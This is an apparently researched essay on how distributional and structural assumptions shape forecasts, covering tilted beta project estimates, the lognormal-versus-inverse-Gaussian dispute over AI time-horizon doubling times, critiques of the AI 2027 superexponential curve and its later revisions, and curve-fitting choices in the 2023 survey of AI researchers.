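Expert estimates can be biased in one direction. Hahn and López Martín (2015), in *Robust project management with the tilted beta distribution*, reviewed studies of how project managers report on their work. In one survey of 56 software project managers, optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias, and the most common reason for it was to avoid delivering bad news. An earlier extension of PERT added equal extra probability at both ends of the range, which widens the forecast's spread but does not correct for optimism.

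Their tilted beta distribution mixes two curves. One is the ordinary beta that PERT uses. The other is a straight line across the whole range, which can slope up towards late finishes or down from early ones. On a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the density is

θ × beta(x) + (1 − θ) × [2v − 2(2v − 1)x].

The parameter θ is the weight on the beta, so θ = 1 gives PERT's original curve, and v sets the tilt of the line. At v = 1/2 the line is flat. At v = 0 it rises from zero to its highest point at the latest possible finish, and at v = 1 it falls from its highest point at the earliest possible finish to zero at the latest. A risk manager who thinks an engineer's three estimates are too hopeful can keep them and choose a low v.

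Hahn and López Martín applied this to a 29-activity project to develop an electronic module, with 10,000 simulated runs for each setting. With PERT's beta, the project had a 95% chance of finishing within about 53.9 days. Giving the straight line a quarter of the weight raised that figure to 57.7 days with no tilt and 60.0 with the strongest tilt towards late finishes. With the same tilt and three-quarters of the weight on the line, it reached 64.7 days, a fifth more than with PERT's beta. A line tilted towards early finishes (v = 3/4) and given a quarter of the weight still raised the figure to 56.0 days, because it put more probability near the maximum than the beta did.

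Hahn and López Martín also disputed what Hajdu and Bokor's comparison of distribution families proved. In that comparison, using a uniform distribution had about the same effect as adding 10% to the PERT estimates. Hahn and López Martín pointed out that 10% can determine whether a large project finishes on time.

The simulation measures how far the results move when the assumptions change, not whether the tilted curve predicts real projects better. The size of the correction depends on someone's judgement of θ and v, so a forecaster who doubts the three original numbers now has to trust two more. With Lifland's 1, 6.9 and 48 months as the minimum, most likely value and maximum, a half-and-half mixture with the strongest late tilt raises the PERT mean from 12.8 months to about 22.5, close to the lognormal's 21.7. The tilt can correct for an optimistic expert, but the curve still gives no probability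 to anything beyond 48 months, where the expert had put 10%.

### The argument over doubling times

Most discussion of tails concerns slow outcomes, but in 2025 Peter Johnson, who criticized the AI 2027 model on the forum LessWrong, worried that the lognormal gives too much weight to extremely fast progress.

The objection concerns the time-horizon gap, which Lifland and Jurkovic simulated from a doubling time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the system completes with a given probability. The evaluation organisation METR found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the trend as of March 2025, and a much wider interval, 0.5 to 18 months, for the period after AI systems saturate the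 RE-Bench tasks. They lowered the estimate because the trend might be accelerating, lowered it again because the trend might overshoot their milestone, and widened it because the mix of tasks would be different. They said they combined these adjustments intuitively.

Johnson argued that the lognormal was the wrong family for a doubling time and proposed the inverse Gaussian, which describes how long a randomly wandering quantity with a steady upward drift takes to first reach a fixed level. Schrödinger and Smoluchowski each derived it in 1915 (Marshall and Olkin, 2007). *Doubling Times in Finance*, a University of Sydney thesis, proves that if an investment's returns are normally distributed, its doubling time follows an inverse Gaussian. Buchen, Partington and colleagues (2017) found that this holds approximately for any distribution of returns. If AI's time horizon grows like an investment,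 with random ups and downs around a trend, the same reasoning would apply to its doublings.

Lifland had the language model Claude plot the lognormal against an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and thought they looked very similar. The inverse Gaussian's parameters, 5.37 and 18.94, correspond to the narrower interval of 2.5 to 9 months. For that interval, the two distributions nearly coincide, and both give a chance of less than one in a thousand that a doubling takes under a month.

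Johnson then narrowed the complaint to the wider distribution. Its matching inverse Gaussian has a mean of 7.97 months and a second parameter, λ, of 1.315. The variance of an inverse Gaussian is the cube of the mean divided by λ, so these two numbers fix the whole curve. Recomputing both distributions gives the following:

| Doubling time after RE-Bench saturation | Lognormal | Inverse Gaussian |
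|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.50 months | 0.44 months |
| Median | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 90th percentile | 18.0 months | 18.7 months |
| Mean | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Chance of less than 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| Chance of less than 0.1 months (3 days) | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The lognormal gives more probability than the inverse Gaussian only to doublings quicker than about 11 days. Above that point the inverse Gaussian predicts faster doublings, with a lower median and a greater chance of doubling within a month. Anyone who replaced the lognormal with the inverse Gaussian in this way to slow the forecast would probably speed it up.

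The remaining factor is the width of the distribution. Johnson noted that moving from the narrower distribution to the wider one makes the mean slower, the median somewhat faster and the 10th percentile five times faster. For the lognormals, the mean doubling time goes from 5.4 to 8.0 months, the median from 4.7 to 3.0 and the 10th percentile from 2.5 to 0.5. A forecaster who widens the distribution only to express more doubt therefore also makes very fast progress far more likely. titotal objected to the lower median because the model applied it even to runs in which the doubling time was supposed to stay constant.

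Johnson offered a test of whether a distribution's spread is plausible. For an inverse Gaussian that describes a growth process, the mean divided by λ, which equals the squared coefficient of variation, should be well below 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. The ratio is 0.28 for the narrower distribution and 6.06 for the wider one. If random fluctuations caused all of the spread, the wider distribution would imply a time horizon that shrinks in 44% of months. That is implausible, because developers rarely lose abilities that their systems already have.

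But the test assumes that the spread comes from random fluctuations, whereas Lifland and Jurkovic's spread mostly reflects ignorance about the trend. Each run of their simulation draws one initial doubling time and bases the whole climb on it, so a fast draw makes every doubling fast. Johnson saw the difficulty, set the objection aside to work out whether it depended on the source of the uncertainty, and later decided that it was correct. If the spread reflects ignorance, the inverse Gaussian loses its special justification. The lognormal also has a practical advantage, because if a doubling time is lognormal then so is the growth rate, and a modeller can estimate either one.

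The two readings lead to different forecasts. Lifland's median estimates put the time horizon at about 2.7 hours when RE-Bench saturates and at 89 hours when the first gap closes, about five doublings later. If one lognormal draw sets the pace for all five, they take a median of 15 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 90 months. If each doubling gets its own independent draw from the matched inverse Gaussian, the median is about 25 months and the interval about 8 to 88. The mean is 40 months in both cases. Independent draws partly average out, so five very fast doublings in a row become rare, and the early end of the interval is almost six months later. Whether there is one draw or five matters more here than the distribution family, for the same reason that correlation mattered so much to the six gaps.

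Narrowing the distribution while keeping its mean would also move the forecast later, as Johnson predicted. An inverse Gaussian with a mean of 8 months and a mean-to-shape ratio of 1 instead of 6 has a median of 5.4 months and a 10th percentile of 1.9 months. However, the forecaster would have to justify the mean, which nobody estimated and which follows only from the interval and the lognormal.

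Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all the changes made to the model in May 2025, but none of them replaced the lognormal for doubling times. Johnson found the original forecast hard to trust because it gave so much weight to the possibility that superhuman coders already existed or were about to arrive. Johnson wrote that a version with a similar median and a much slower 10th percentile would have made an arrival before 2030 more believable, so the argument did not point only towards later dates.

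## The view that the model's structure matters more than its input distributions

Much of the probability on early dates that troubled Johnson came from an equation rather than an expert's interval. Forecasters who put structure first argue that a model's equations, and any numbers the modeller fixes instead of sampling, can largely determine the forecast before any inputs are drawn. Their main example is time-horizon extension, the simpler of the two methods in the AI 2027 timelines forecast.

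### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

Time-horizon extension leaves out most of the gaps. It projects the 80% time horizon forward until it is long enough for a superhuman coder, then adds a few months for cost and speed. Lifland and Jurkovic started the horizon at 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of working time, with an 80% interval of 1 month to 1,200 years. That is 80 times Jurkovic's central estimate of 1.5 months.

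The first doubling of the horizon takes about 4.5 months, and the length of later doublings depends on which of three curves a run uses. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

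If the first superexponential doubling takes T0, the next ones take 0.9 × T0, 0.81 × T0 and so on. The total time for n doublings is a geometric series:

T0 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T0 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds T0 / 0.1, or ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so a horizon that starts growing in March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028.

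The forecast described this rule in words, and titotal turned it into a formula. For these numbers, the horizon after t months is H = H0 / (1 − t/45)^6.58, where H0 is the starting horizon. The formula divides by zero at 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, which has no meaning as a length of time.

The limit doesn't depend on the starting point or the target. The table leaves out any help AI gives to research and uses a first doubling time of 4.5 months throughout.

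| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland's target takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's with exponential growth, but less than 8 months longer with superexponential growth. In the superexponential case, even the top of Lifland's interval, 1,200 years, takes only about 4 months longer to reach than the 10-year figure, so refining the target would barely change these forecasts.

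### Fifteen nanoseconds

The last two rows correspond to a test by a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the real one. A system with that horizon could do nothing useful, yet the simulation's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The most likely date stayed so early because each superexponential run must finish within a limited time. That limit is 25 to 90 months for first doublings of 2.5 to 9 months (the 80% interval), and AI's help with research shortens it further. The median depends on the weights. Superexponential runs make up 45% of the total, so if they all finish early, the median falls where another 5% have finished, which is about the fastest eleventh of the exponential and subexponential runs. Johnson found that in the superexponential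 runs alone, starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours gave almost the same dates.

The starting point did have some effect, since the original median was 2027. Lifland first responded that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different results, and that a model might reasonably fail at such extreme settings. Lifland later agreed that the behaviour at very short horizons was wrong. Because the case for superexponential growth is stronger at long horizons, Lifland said, anyone who cuts the starting horizon drastically should also cut the 45%, which the simulation had held fixed.

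In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that growth could become superexponential partway through a run, with a rising chance as the horizon lengthened. Growth now had a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start and a 10% chance of being subexponential, and otherwise began as exponential and sped up later. titotal thought this was no better supported. If the trend is still exponential today, the recent acceleration in METR's data is no longer evidence for superexponential growth, which leaves only Lifland's intuition that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from 1-day to 10-day tasks.

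### Several curves, one set of data

titotal's wider complaint was that nothing in the data singled out the 10% rule. METR had measured 11 AI models, and titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable parameters each to those points. One was a superexponential in which each doubling took 8.4% less time. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", accelerates more gently. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

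titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument about which data points to trust, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
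| Exponential at the faster 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the 2019–25 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | never | never |

Changing the target moves the date by at most four years, while changing the curve can move it from 2026 to never. titotal endorsed none of the six curves and chose them to make a point, so their spread is not a probability distribution. The mid-2026 dates have also passed, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project still placed even its weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, in the future.

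Lifland and Jurkovic gave several reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this suggests slower growth, because if companies held older models longer before release, those models' abilities arrived earlier than the graph shows. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was the recent fall in METR's doubling time, which is some evidence of acceleration but is consistent with many growth curves.

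The argument Lifland still relies on is conceptual. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in 2026, Lifland reasoned that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then be high at every length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. The original forecast was more cautious, noting that the measured horizon might never become infinite because METR grades AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than a human.

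If the argument is right, it shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but not that it reaches infinity within 45 months or even 45 years. Lifland told AXRP that it is "very hard to set the shape of the superexponential" and called this one of the method's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree wildly about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need.

Benchmarks and gaps, the method Lifland preferred, contains a similar assumption. Its RE-Bench saturation date drew on a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, above the 1.5 needed for saturation, and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year. But titotal noted that a ceiling of 1.4 would make saturation impossible, and that fitting the curve without an assumed ceiling put the ceiling close to the scores AI had already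 reached. The forecasters had some grounds for a higher ceiling, because estimates of the best possible scores on the tasks averaged 1.67. Still, they tested only ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all of which allow saturation.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, replied to titotal in June 2025. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and conceded that their choice of superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, though they found quadexp less plausible. They maintained that a model has to include important effects even when no data can determine them precisely. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and their updated model gave that outcome a chance of more than 10% even with no built-in superexponential growth.

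### A missing subtraction

Even the exponential runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time, because the simulation speeds up research as AI improves. titotal reported that removing this speedup from Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps forecast moved its median four years later but barely changed its most likely date.

In the median case, AI multiplied the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. To check the equation, titotal ran it backwards to 2022. The result implied that AI progress had become about two-thirds faster since then, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. titotal concluded that the equation was bad.

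In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding error in that equation. A multiplier of 1.1 means a speed-up of 0.1 over unaided research, and they had intended to raise the speed-up smoothly from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the speed-up should have been √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead interpolated the multiplier itself, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The error made the median arrival date about nine months too early.

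The intended equation would also have passed titotal's check much more easily. When run backwards in time, its multiplier approaches 1 and never falls below it, whereas the faulty version's falls towards zero. Changing the input distributions would not have revealed the size of this error, because every run contained it.

Lifland's May 2025 revision allows a rough comparison between changes to equations and changes to inputs, because Lifland published how much each change moved the median.

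| Change in May 2025 | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Chance of superexponential growth rises with the horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
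| New forecast of growth in research staff | no change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% rule | 1 month later | 1 month later |

The largest change in both columns comes from a new equation. The old model assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the rate of improvement. The new one assumed that each doubling of total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so improvements become harder to find.

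The last row is a partial answer to titotal, who thought it was crazy to fix the 10% and called it one of the most influential numbers in the model. Its value does matter a lot. With Lifland's target and no help from AI, the superexponential path takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the one before, 37 months at 10%, and 22 months at 20%. But giving the number a distribution centred near 10% makes some runs faster and others slower, so the median barely changes. The one-month change is also within the random noise of 5,000 runs.

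### The same parameter in the newer model

The December 2025 model kept the superexponential option but made it more flexible. Its time horizon grows with effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) instead of calendar time, so growth can slow when investment does. A single parameter sets the increase in effective compute that each doubling of the horizon needs, as a fraction of what the previous doubling needed. At 1, growth is exponential. At 0.9, it is superexponential, and the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the increase needed for the first doubling, as before. At 0.99, the limit is 100 times that increase, so a forecast covering 16 doublings hardly differs from an exponential one.

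Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that this parameter "could change the date of automated coder from 2028 to 2049". Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model and suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this one's value. Kwa's eight-parameter model does not use the time horizon.

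Kokotajlo had already tried the exponential version. With the other inputs unchanged, it moved the median for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. But when Kokotajlo also changed the doubling time to the roughly 4 months seen since 2024, the median moved back to 2030, undoing most of the effect of changing the curve. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed, because an exponential trend changes what the time horizon means and so perhaps what the target should be.

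The AI Futures Project also broke down why its new model put a superhuman coder about five years later than time-horizon extension had, using Lifland's median inputs and the superexponential curve in both models. A weaker effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder accounted for about two years, and including the computing power needed for experiments added about one more. New parameter estimates accounted for about a year, as did slower expected growth in computing power and staff. So roughly three of the five years came from changes to the model's equations and two from changes to its inputs.

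Inputs alone can also move the forecast by more than a year. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this to new measurements of AI models, a shorter doubling time (4 months instead of 5.5) and a shorter required horizon (1 year instead of 3).

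### Three anchors

By August 2026 the group saw its reliance on the time horizon as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that people strongly disagree about the superexponential trend, which leads to vastly different predictions. They also doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They kept the time-horizon method but added two others for estimating how much effective compute the milestone requires.

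One method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue rises exponentially with the capability of its models, and the forecaster guesses the revenue at which coding would be fully automated. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and 5 months for each doubling of uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

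The shape of the curve has a much smaller effect over 4.25 doublings than over 16, because the effect compounds with each doubling. If each doubling of uplift took 10% less time than the one before, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 18. The same change would cut Lifland's time-horizon path from 73 months to 37.

The present uplift is now the hard number to estimate. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. A present uplift of 1.04 would put the milestone 44 months away, and 4 would put it 13 months away. The uplift method therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to the curve but quite sensitive to the measurement of present uplift, which researchers can improve.

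The model combines the three methods using each forecaster's weights. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and Lifland and colleagues found the agreement somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three methods, and all three feed into the same equations for computing power, staff and AI's effect on research. Lifland had also seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting the uplift inputs. After each forecaster's manual adjustments, the medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Brendan Halstead at January 2029.

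### A surprise in November 2026

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was their most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

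The forecasters kept the model and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that could replace all of a company's human researchers, was February 2027. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later. Simple extrapolations outside the model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

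Filtering changes which inputs remain but doesn't change the equations. If the inputs were wrong, the remaining runs should forecast better. If an equation was wrong, some of the remaining runs match the observation only because unusual inputs compensated for the error, and they may go wrong again later. Lifland and colleagues considered both explanations and could not reach a strong conclusion. The revised dates are also sensitive to the estimated speed-up. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warned that small differences in the rate of acceleration can lead to very different dates, and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

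In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that the model treats a later step, the move from a superhuman researcher to AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task, as just another milestone of AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that this step needs data from fields outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. METR's estimate covers only research inside an AI company, so it cannot settle that dispute. Changing the distributions of the existing inputs cannot settle it either, because the equations leave out the possible delay.

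### When a curve becomes an input

The 45% weight on superexponential growth complicates the view that structure matters most, because each run draws a growth curve as well as a doubling time, which makes the curve an input too. Lifland told AXRP that the two main curves got equal weight because, although Lifland thought growth probably should be superexponential, there was little empirical support and many people disagreed. Lifland now puts about 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide spread for its strength. To set that strength, Lifland first judged how much harder some jumps in task length are than others, without looking at what the answers implied for the curve.

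A simplified version of the original method allows a comparison of the weight with other inputs. It starts at a task length of 15 minutes, ends at 10 years, and leaves out AI's help with research and the smaller adjustments. The doubling time is lognormal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, and subexponential growth always has a 10% weight.

| Version | Median time to reach the target |
|---|---|
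| Lifland's weights: 45% superexponential, 45% exponential | 60 months |
| Superexponential weight cut to zero | 82 months |
| Superexponential weight raised to 90% | 42 months |
| Median first doubling of 7 months, METR's 2019–25 trend | 88 months |
| Median first doubling of 3.5 months, METR's trend from 2024 | 44 months |
| Lognormal doubling time replaced by Johnson's inverse Gaussian | 60 months |

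The choice of curve matters far more here than the distribution family for the doubling time. But the choice between METR's two measured trends matters just as much as the curve, and that is a disagreement about an input's central value.

Unlike most inputs, a weight on curves can make the median jump from one group of runs to the other when the curves lead to very different dates. With the 15-nanosecond start, raising the superexponential weight from 45% to 55% in the stripped-down version brings the median forward from about 140 months to 89. With the real starting point, the same change brings it forward by only 5 months, because the groups overlap.

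Publishing a separate date for each curve avoids the problem. The AI Futures Project did this for time-horizon extension when it introduced the newer model. With Lifland's median inputs, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. Readers who disagree with the 45% weight can then apply their own.

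## Do survey dates for human-level AI depend on the curve fitted to the answers?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts use estimates from two or three people at a time. A survey collects the same kind of estimate from hundreds of people, so an analyst has to fit hundreds of curves and then combine them. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Two teams have analysed the 2023 edition with different curves, so comparing their results directly tests how much the curve matters. Researchers answered that edition in October 2023, and respondents to the next edition gave earlier dates.

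### Three answers and a gamma curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 edition, which drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Random subsets of these researchers were asked about two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when people could build machines to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

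Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, which Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half estimated the chance of the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years, the fixed-years framing. For HLMI the longest period was 40 years instead of 50, a mistake in an earlier edition that the team kept so that the editions would stay comparable.

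Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, which gave the probability that the milestone would have arrived by any given year. For each year, they averaged these probabilities across respondents. The average reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

Fitting a curve to each respondent's answers is hard to avoid. If one respondent gives a 30% chance within 20 years and another gives a 50% chance within 25 years, averaging their forecasts requires estimating both probabilities for the same year.

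### The raw answers

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the answers as respondents gave them, before any fitting. These are the numbers of years from the half who were asked for years:

| Milestone and probability | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| HLMI, 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
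| HLMI, 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| FAOL, 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| FAOL, 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| FAOL, 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

The median respondent expected a 50% chance of FAOL after 70 years, while the mean answer was about 784,000 years. Most of that mean probably comes from Grace and colleagues recording answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years. Four such answers among the 875 people who gave years for HLMI would produce a mean of 457,000 years, the table's figure for a 90% chance. For FAOL, if about half of the 774 respondents gave years, three such answers would account for nearly all of the 784,000.

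An average of years would depend on the arbitrary number that Grace and colleagues recorded for "never". If they had chosen a billion years, the mean would be about ten times larger. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because a respondent who answers "never" has a curve close to zero in every year that matters, whatever number is recorded. Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the value they chose.

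### Where a gamma misses

Like the lognormal, the gamma has only two parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, though it sometimes comes very close. For an imaginary respondent who gave the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, the gamma that passes through 5 and 50 has a median of 19.4 years, while the lognormal through the same two points has a median of 15.8. For the median FAOL answers of 40, 70 and 100 years, a gamma fitted the same way has a median of about 65, compared with the stated 70.

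Real answers are often harder to fit. Adamczewski ranked the fitted gammas from best to worst and judged the middle one acceptable. Among roughly the worst 15%, the gamma tended to pass almost exactly through two points and miss the third badly. The missed point was always the 10% or the 90% point.

In one of these cases, the respondent thought the milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gave it 99.98%. This cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%. In odds, the change is from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski calculated the ratio between these odds as 777.

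Part of the trouble comes from the loss function, the formula that scores how badly a curve misses the points. A computer tries many gammas and keeps the one with the lowest score. If p is the probability a respondent gave and q the probability on the fitted curve, the two formulas that Adamczewski compared are:

- squared error: the sum of (p − q)²
- log loss: minus the sum of p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

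Grace and colleagues used squared error. Under that formula, moving a 90% point to 99.98% adds about 0.01 to the error, the same as moving a 50% point to 60%. Moving the 90% point upward can never add more than 0.01, because the curve cannot rise above 100%. When three points are hard to fit together, the smallest total error therefore often comes from missing an outer point badly, which explains why the 50% point was always fitted well.

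Log loss penalises false certainty much more. Fitting 99.98% to an answer of 90% adds 0.53 to the score of a perfect fit, about 26 times as much as the 0.02 added by fitting 60% to an answer of 50%. For either answer, the penalty grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 100%. When Adamczewski refitted the gammas with log loss, the extreme misses disappeared.

### Curves that pass through every point

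Log loss spreads the error more sensibly, but a gamma distribution still cannot match three arbitrary points. Adamczewski objected that the earlier analysts had given no reason for using the gamma. Overriding an expert's stated beliefs, Adamczewski argued, needs a theoretical reason, such as evidence that the quantity is a sum of many small parts.

His alternative was a set of "flexible" distributions that he had developed. They use interpolation, drawing a smooth curve that passes exactly through three or more given points. An analyst can leave them unbounded or set a limit at either end. The method is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect how one curve is selected from the many smooth curves that pass through the same points. But the fitted curves for this survey and the rest of the code are public, so anyone can check the combined results.

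Replacing squared error with log loss barely changed the combined forecast, and replacing the gamma with the flexible curves changed it only slightly more. Adamczewski also tried older families such as the Weibull and the generalised gamma, with both loss functions, and ran many other variations. The choice of distribution family had no dramatic effect in any of them. He was highly confident that the flexible curves were an improvement, but judged their effect on the numbers to be minimal.

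### Why the misses barely matter in the average

The project-planning studies found the same pattern, but the central limit theorem cannot explain it here, because the survey analysts combine opinions about one date and do not add up durations. Adamczewski suggests that most of the gamma fits were good enough. He also plotted the misses and found that several sets were lopsided, although in most of them about 80% of the misses were quite close to zero. He wrote that he did "not fully understand" why the effect was so muted and had not made a rigorous analysis a priority.

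Some of the effect comes from how averaging works. The odds ratio of 777 is a gap of only 10 percentage points, and the average is taken over probabilities, not odds. If 15% of respondents had curves that were 10 points too high in the same year, the average for that year would rise by 1.5 points. In the raw HLMI answers, the average probability rises by about one point a year between 20 and 40 years ahead, so the combined date would move by a year or two. The real effect should be smaller, because respondents put their 90% points in different years, and curves that are too low at some respondents' 10% points lower the average.

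Another of Adamczewski's experiments supports this explanation. He combined the answers with the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme predictions much more weight. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Many respondents gave 0% or 100%, which breaks the calculation, so he first replaced the most extreme values with milder ones. When he did this for everything below about 10% and above about 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary average. Differences beyond those limits, where the gamma makes its worst errors, therefore barely affect the ordinary average.

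A calculation without any fitted curve gives almost the same date as the gammas. Among respondents who received fixed years, the average chance of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40. A straight line between those two averages crosses 50% after about 35 years, compared with 34 years for the gamma fits.

The same shortcut fails for FAOL. Respondents who received fixed years gave it an average chance of 24.7% within 50 years, the longest period they were asked about. Any 50% date for this group lies beyond that period, so it has to come from the fitted curve. The choice of distribution family is most likely to matter here, if it matters anywhere in the survey.

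### Mean or median

Once each respondent has a curve, the analyst can average the probabilities for each year or take their median. If three of ten respondents are certain of 2030, four are certain of 2070 and three say never, the average is 30% from 2030 and 70% from 2070 onwards. The median is zero until 2070 and 100% from then on. The median forecast is more confident because it leaves out the respondents who said 2030 or never.

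The fixed-years answers have the same feature, with no curves involved:

| Milestone and period | Average probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

In the early years, a minority of respondents who give high probabilities lifts the average above the median. In later years, a minority who still doubt the milestone will have been reached pulls the average below the median. Adamczewski found this crossover in all six milestones he plotted, and it was strongest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, so few respondents held a view close to the average.

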